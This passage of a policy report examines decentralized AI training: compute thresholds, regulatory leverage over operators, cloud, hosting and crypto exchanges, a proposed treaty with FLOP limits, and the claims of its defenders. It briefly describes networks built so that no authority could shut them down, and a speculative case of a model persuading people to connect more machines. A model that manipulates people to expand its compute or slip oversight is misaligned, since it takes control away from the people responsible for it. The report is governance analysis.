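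*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Such agreements assume that dangerous training needs more chips than anyone could hide. If it needs fewer, secret projects become easier and a pause in AI development could not safely last as long. Vladimir Nesov replied that the most capable models may be exceptions. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 could have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If newer methods are three times as efficient, a model of that level would still take 10^26 FLOP.

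Nesov's numbers are guesses, but his distinction matters. Anthropic said "most", so the largest Claude models could be above the US threshold, and a model below 10^26 FLOP can easily be above the EU's 10^25. Anthropic's statement shows that 10^26 FLOP no longer separates the most advanced models from the rest, because some of them are below it, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a leading model with Covenant-72B's resources.

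A threshold also counts only the compute that goes into a particular model, which leaves out most of the experiments a company runs to find better methods. Huxiu reports that Marin's developers used about 1% of their final run's compute on a series of smaller test models. They could build on years of published research, though, and a company developing new methods may use far more. A collective with enough chips for one large run could still lack the experiments, data and staff to use them as well as Anthropic does. These gaps are a better reason to expect collectives to stay behind than the FLOP total of their largest run.

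Some researchers would add a measure that tracks ability more closely than compute does. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, the prediction error of a model before its later training. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A better training method lowers the loss even if the FLOP total stays the same. But pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, where models learn much of what they can do as assistants and agents.

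Loss has a practical advantage for collectives because anyone with the weights can measure it. Nobody can say how many operations went into Teutonic-I, but its organizers compared the losses of two models in each of the contest's 2,163 duels. The comparison only works if everyone uses the same test text and contributors haven't trained on it.

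## Where regulators could act, and the case against acting

Every decentralized run documented so far depended on companies that a regulator could find and question. These companies designed the runs, rented out chips, stored the files or traded the tokens that paid contributors. Existing laws give authorities some power over all of them, but mostly to obtain information or act against illegal conduct, not to control training. Defenders of decentralized training see little need for more powers, because its models are less capable than others that anyone can already download. That argument is sound for now, but their claims about sharing power are harder to reconcile with how the projects worked.

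### The companies that design the runs

The operator of a training run knows more about it than anyone else. Prime Intellect, Nous, Covenant AI and Pluralis chose their models, data and settings, so a regulator could ask any of them for the training data, a list of participants, safety test results and advance notice of a larger run. The EU's AI Office can demand information from providers covered by the AI Act. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can demand documents from a company it suspects of misleading the public, which could include falsely claiming that nobody controls a network.

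These companies could lose customers and investors if they refuse. Prime Intellect's coding assistant, for example, had more than 300,000 downloads in about its first two months, as Thomas, Müller and Karten report in *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (2026).

However, operators can't answer every question. Covenant AI knew its contributors mainly as blockchain identities, and Teutonic has no known company to ask.

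### Cloud companies

Macrocosmos rented the chips for Orion-100B from several providers, and Nous tested its software on machines from Oracle, Lambda Labs and others. A regulator could ask such companies which customers rented large numbers of chips, for how long, and which other machines those chips exchanged data with.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* cites two researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who think fears about losing track of training are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data-center capacity to train a leading model, and cloud companies already collect data on their customers' usage and network traffic. If the government ran a program for sharing this data, it could spot a customer who had split one large training run across several providers.

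Heim and Pilz were mainly discussing large companies with several sites, and their argument is weaker for collectives of today's size. Covenant-72B used an average of 17 servers at a time, possibly with 17 different owners. A cloud company that rented out one of them would have seen an ordinary business customer paying about $50 an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need hundreds of servers and would be easier to notice, especially if many came from the same provider.

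US export law gives the government some power here. The Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that cloud companies may need a license if they know that a customer from China or certain other countries is training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In January 2024 the department had proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report large training runs. Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that work on these checks was moving too slowly. Checks on cloud customers would not reveal contributors who use their own hardware, as many of Pluralis-8B's volunteers presumably did.

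### Storage and model-hosting companies

Hugging Face is involved in almost every case. It hosts the weights of INTELLECT-1, Consilience, Covenant-72B and Teutonic-I. Psyche's machines can download the current model from it, and Teutonic's contestants used it to submit their challengers. Cloudflare stored all the updates that Covenant-72B's contributors exchanged.

A regulator could ask companies that host models who controls an account and when files were uploaded, or ask them to remove a model. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national authorities can order a hosting service to identify a user or to act against specific illegal content. US investigators can generally get a customer's name and payment details with a subpoena, but usually need a warrant for private files.

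Open weights are not illegal in themselves, so an order to remove them would need another basis, such as a recall by the AI Office. Such an order also wouldn't reach copies already downloaded. Hugging Face and the code-hosting site GitHub signed an open letter about open weights in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories conceded that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still opposed a ban, partly because people defending against AI-assisted cyberattacks need capable models too.

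The letter responded to talk of a US ban on Chinese open-weight models, as Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) recounts. Such a ban could disrupt collectives even if they weren't named in it, because INTELLECT-2 and Hermes 4.3 started from Chinese models, and Teutonic-I probably did too. The ban would not affect projects that train from scratch, as INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B did.

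### Exchanges that trade the tokens

Bittensor contributors who need to pay for chips or electricity have to sell some of their tokens. US and EU anti-money-laundering rules require cryptocurrency exchanges to verify customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. An investigator could therefore ask an exchange who owns an account that received tokens from a particular blockchain address. The answer might identify a Teutonic winner or the operator of an important validator.

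Payment records don't show what somebody trained, and they don't cover unpaid contributors, such as those who lent machines for INTELLECT-1. Stopping all trade in TAO would be crude, because it would cut the income of 128 subnets, many of which have nothing to do with training language models. Sanctions could target particular people, but the Tornado Cash decision limits their use against software that nobody controls.

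### A network that nobody could shut down

All these options depend on a collective needing somebody's services. Kryś and colleagues worry about a fully peer-to-peer network, where regulators would have no company to order to stop. The participating machines would assign the work, check each other's results with cryptographic proofs and replace any machine that failed.

They consider this a bigger challenge than open weights alone. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but serving a large one to many users takes specialized chips that most people can't afford and that usually sit in data centers. The authorities can go to the operators of those data centers. A peer-to-peer network could remove this option if it ran the finished model as well as trained it. This matters most for models too large for one server. Covenant-72B is small enough for a single contributor to keep running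 without a network, since it takes up 144 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

Long, whose company Pluralis is trying to build such a network, also raises the more speculative danger that a model good at influencing people could persuade them to connect more machines.

No documented run has been fully peer-to-peer. Psyche came closest by replacing the coordinating server with a blockchain program, but Nous still made the main decisions.

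Newer methods might reduce the need for a central party. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a method that divides a model into blocks that machines can train separately, without waiting for each other's results at every step. The design allows either a coordinator or a group of peers to distribute the current version of the model. But in a test of six workers training one model together, all six ran on a single eight-chip server, and a coordinator combined their updates.

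*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if training across many sites continues to grow, governments could within a decade lose the ability to physically detect the largest runs. That would undermine most proposals for controlling AI through chips.

### Why export controls would still matter

Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to remain relevant because low-communication training lets people use chips in more places without reducing the number they need. Large companies can also adopt any method that works well for collectives, and they have far more chips to use it on. Kryś and colleagues suggest focusing the controls more on the speed of a chip's memory and on the equipment that connects chips within a server.

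Covenant-72B supports their view, because even a permissionless contributor needed eight of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Pluralis-8B is a harder case, since its contributors used graphics cards that many hobbyists own. Export controls also work country by country, so they can keep chips from contributors in a restricted country but not from those who live where anyone can buy them.

Epoch AI concludes that decentralized projects limit which models regulation can affect, at least if enforcement relies on training taking place in large data centers. Officials who can oversee only those sites will miss any model that a collective can train without one. On this reasoning, regulators already cannot reach models trained with up to about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, the compute used for Covenant-72B, and that limit will rise if collectives grow.

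But watching data centers is only one way to enforce a rule. Covenant AI was a known company with a chief executive, and a regulator could have written to it without locating any of the chips. The limit Epoch AI describes would be much more serious for a collective that also had no run operator.

### An international limit of 10^24 FLOP

Current runs are far below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and the US states' threshold, but some researchers want much lower limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China. They work at MIRI and believe that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Their draft has three limits:

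- A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- A ban on using more than 10^23 FLOP to train a model further after its initial training. This limit also covers any further training of models that existed before the treaty.
- Advance approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP.

The existing runs compare with the proposed limits as follows:

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^22 (approval) | Share of 10^24 (ban) |
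|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-13B | 4.9 × 10^21 | Half | 0.5% |
| Pluralis-8B | 3.1 × 10^22 | 3 times | 3% |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | 6 times | 6% |
| Consilience (version tested) | 2.9 × 10^23 | 29 times | 29% |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 48 times | 48% |

Training Covenant-72B therefore used almost half the compute at which the ban would apply. At the speed calculated earlier from its published settings, the same network would have reached the limit of 10^24 FLOP after about 165 days of uninterrupted training. The full Consilience run would have used nearly five times the limit.

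If Teutonic-I started from an older Qwen model and the treaty had been in force, the lower limit of 10^23 would have applied. The winning line of contestants would have exceeded that limit if they had used about five eight-chip servers on average over the 60 days.

The treaty would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to keep that hardware in a monitored facility. The basic Covenant-72B server has eight B200s, which have about the same computing power as 18 H100s, so it would exceed the limit on its own. An INTELLECT-1 node has only eight H100s, but the draft counts chips that are "networked to perform workloads together" as one cluster, so the whole INTELLECT-1 network would still be covered.

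Small groups of chips would be much harder to find than to define. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with 10,000 H100s, but that finding sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They chose a threshold of 16 H100s partly because that many would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

For runs that need approval, the treaty would require US and Chinese inspectors to be physically present at the training facility and to agree in writing before work began. Covenant-72B had no single facility. A collective could comply only by moving its work into monitored sites, so the treaty would probably end permissionless training above 10^22 FLOP. Small public runs such as Pluralis-13B could continue.

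The proposed limits are low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods produce more capable models from the same compute. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into such methods. They argue that consumer computers would otherwise eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them might be impossible and would certainly be undesirable.

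The treaty has no prospect of being adopted soon, and its authors say the political will doesn't yet exist. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar worldwide cap, which governments would enforce through chip supply chains, licenses and export controls.

A limit of 10^24 FLOP makes sense only if it applies to everyone. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded it, many of them with open weights. Stopping a collective from training one more would achieve little while companies continued to release stronger ones.

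### Would decentralized training spread power?

Defenders of decentralized training first point to the power of the largest companies. Long argues, for example, that if most students learn from AI tutors that run on a few companies' models, those companies can shape what students believe, including about whether such concentration is bad. He adds that smaller countries can't afford to train leading models, but could contribute chips to a shared model in return for part-ownership and a say in its design.

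The projects describe their aims in similar terms. LambdaClass, which helps build Psyche, wants to move control away from a few centralized actors. Toth and Oprisa, whose company is Spheroid Labs, want people to be able to train models without depending on the largest cloud companies. Brukhman (2026) argues in *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* that the usual picture of a US-China contest misses a third competitor. He founded CoinFund, which has invested in Pluralis, so he has a financial interest in the idea.

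In the documented runs, control stayed centralized even though the hardware was distributed. No run is known to have given contributors or a government a vote on the model's design. Long also expects collaboration to reduce the pressure to race, but Bittensor's subnets compete for token emissions, and Teutonic's early rules gave all the contributors' rewards to whoever had the best model.

Open weights have done more to spread power. Anyone with suitable hardware can run or change Covenant-72B without asking Covenant AI. But the same is true of open models that a single company trains, so this isn't a benefit of decentralized training in particular.

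In March 2026, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that decentralized training could move the frontier of AI from single organizations with huge amounts of compute to a "larger federated collective", but only if it caught up with those organizations. He said Covenant-72B showed that such training can produce models of some use, though still far from the frontier. He could imagine a more modest future in which collectives train many of the models that run on people's own devices, while companies' proprietary models dominate the cloud.

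The Decentralization Research Center makes a related case in *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), which draws on 36 interviews. It finds that chip manufacturing and the largest training runs remain concentrated, but argues that alternatives can be useful without matching the frontier.

Apart from such statements of purpose, the larger projects do not appear to have published detailed policy positions in 2026. None of the companies that organized the runs described here are among the first 25 signatories of Nvidia's July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*.

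### Public participation and openness

The claim that decentralized training lets the public take part is better supported. Hobbyists could join Pluralis's public runs with a single graphics card. However, hardware costs kept most people out of Covenant-72B, and Nous Research planned to screen the suppliers for Psyche's test network.

Long also argues that openness about a shared model's data and training methods would eliminate the risk of someone secretly building in harmful behavior. Prime Intellect and Covenant AI published much of this information, but Teutonic's organizers did not. Even a complete list of datasets wouldn't rule out harmful updates from a malicious contributor.

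### Training on private data

Kryś and colleagues think private data may give decentralized training an advantage over conventional methods. People and companies hold far more data than they publish, including conversations, security camera recordings and measurements from cars. In principle, they could train a copy of the model on their own machines and share only the updates. Countries could likewise cooperate on a model without sending their citizens' data abroad.

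None of the large runs tried training on private data, so they provide no evidence that it would work. INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B were all trained mainly on public web pages. Using private data would also require changes to their designs. Covenant AI, for example, caught copied updates by testing them on text it had assigned to each contributor, which would not work if only the contributor could see the text. Keeping the data with contributors would not guarantee privacy either, because updates can reveal some of the data behind them.

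### How much risk the models add

Defenders can also argue that a model adds little danger if people can already download a better one. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralized training by this "marginal risk". They take no position on whether decentralized training is good overall, but say governments may not need to intervene if it stays well behind the frontier and society develops adequate defenses.

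The record so far supports this argument. Covenant-72B only roughly matched a Meta model from 2023, and Teutonic-I probably gets much of its ability from a Chinese model that anyone can download. Anyone who wanted to misuse a capable model would have had better options than either.

But the argument could fail even if no collective catches up with the leading companies. Kryś and colleagues point out that decentralized training would matter more if the companies that now release open weights stopped doing so. A US ban on Chinese models could have a similar effect by removing some of the strongest alternatives. A collective's model might then be among the best available to download, even if it had not improved.

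Low marginal risk is also weak evidence of a particular model's quality. Teutonic-I, for example, came with no record of safety training. The existence of stronger models does not protect a company that builds a product on it from any hidden faults. Asking the publisher for test results and a list of training data would address this problem and be much less burdensome than restricting who may contribute chips.
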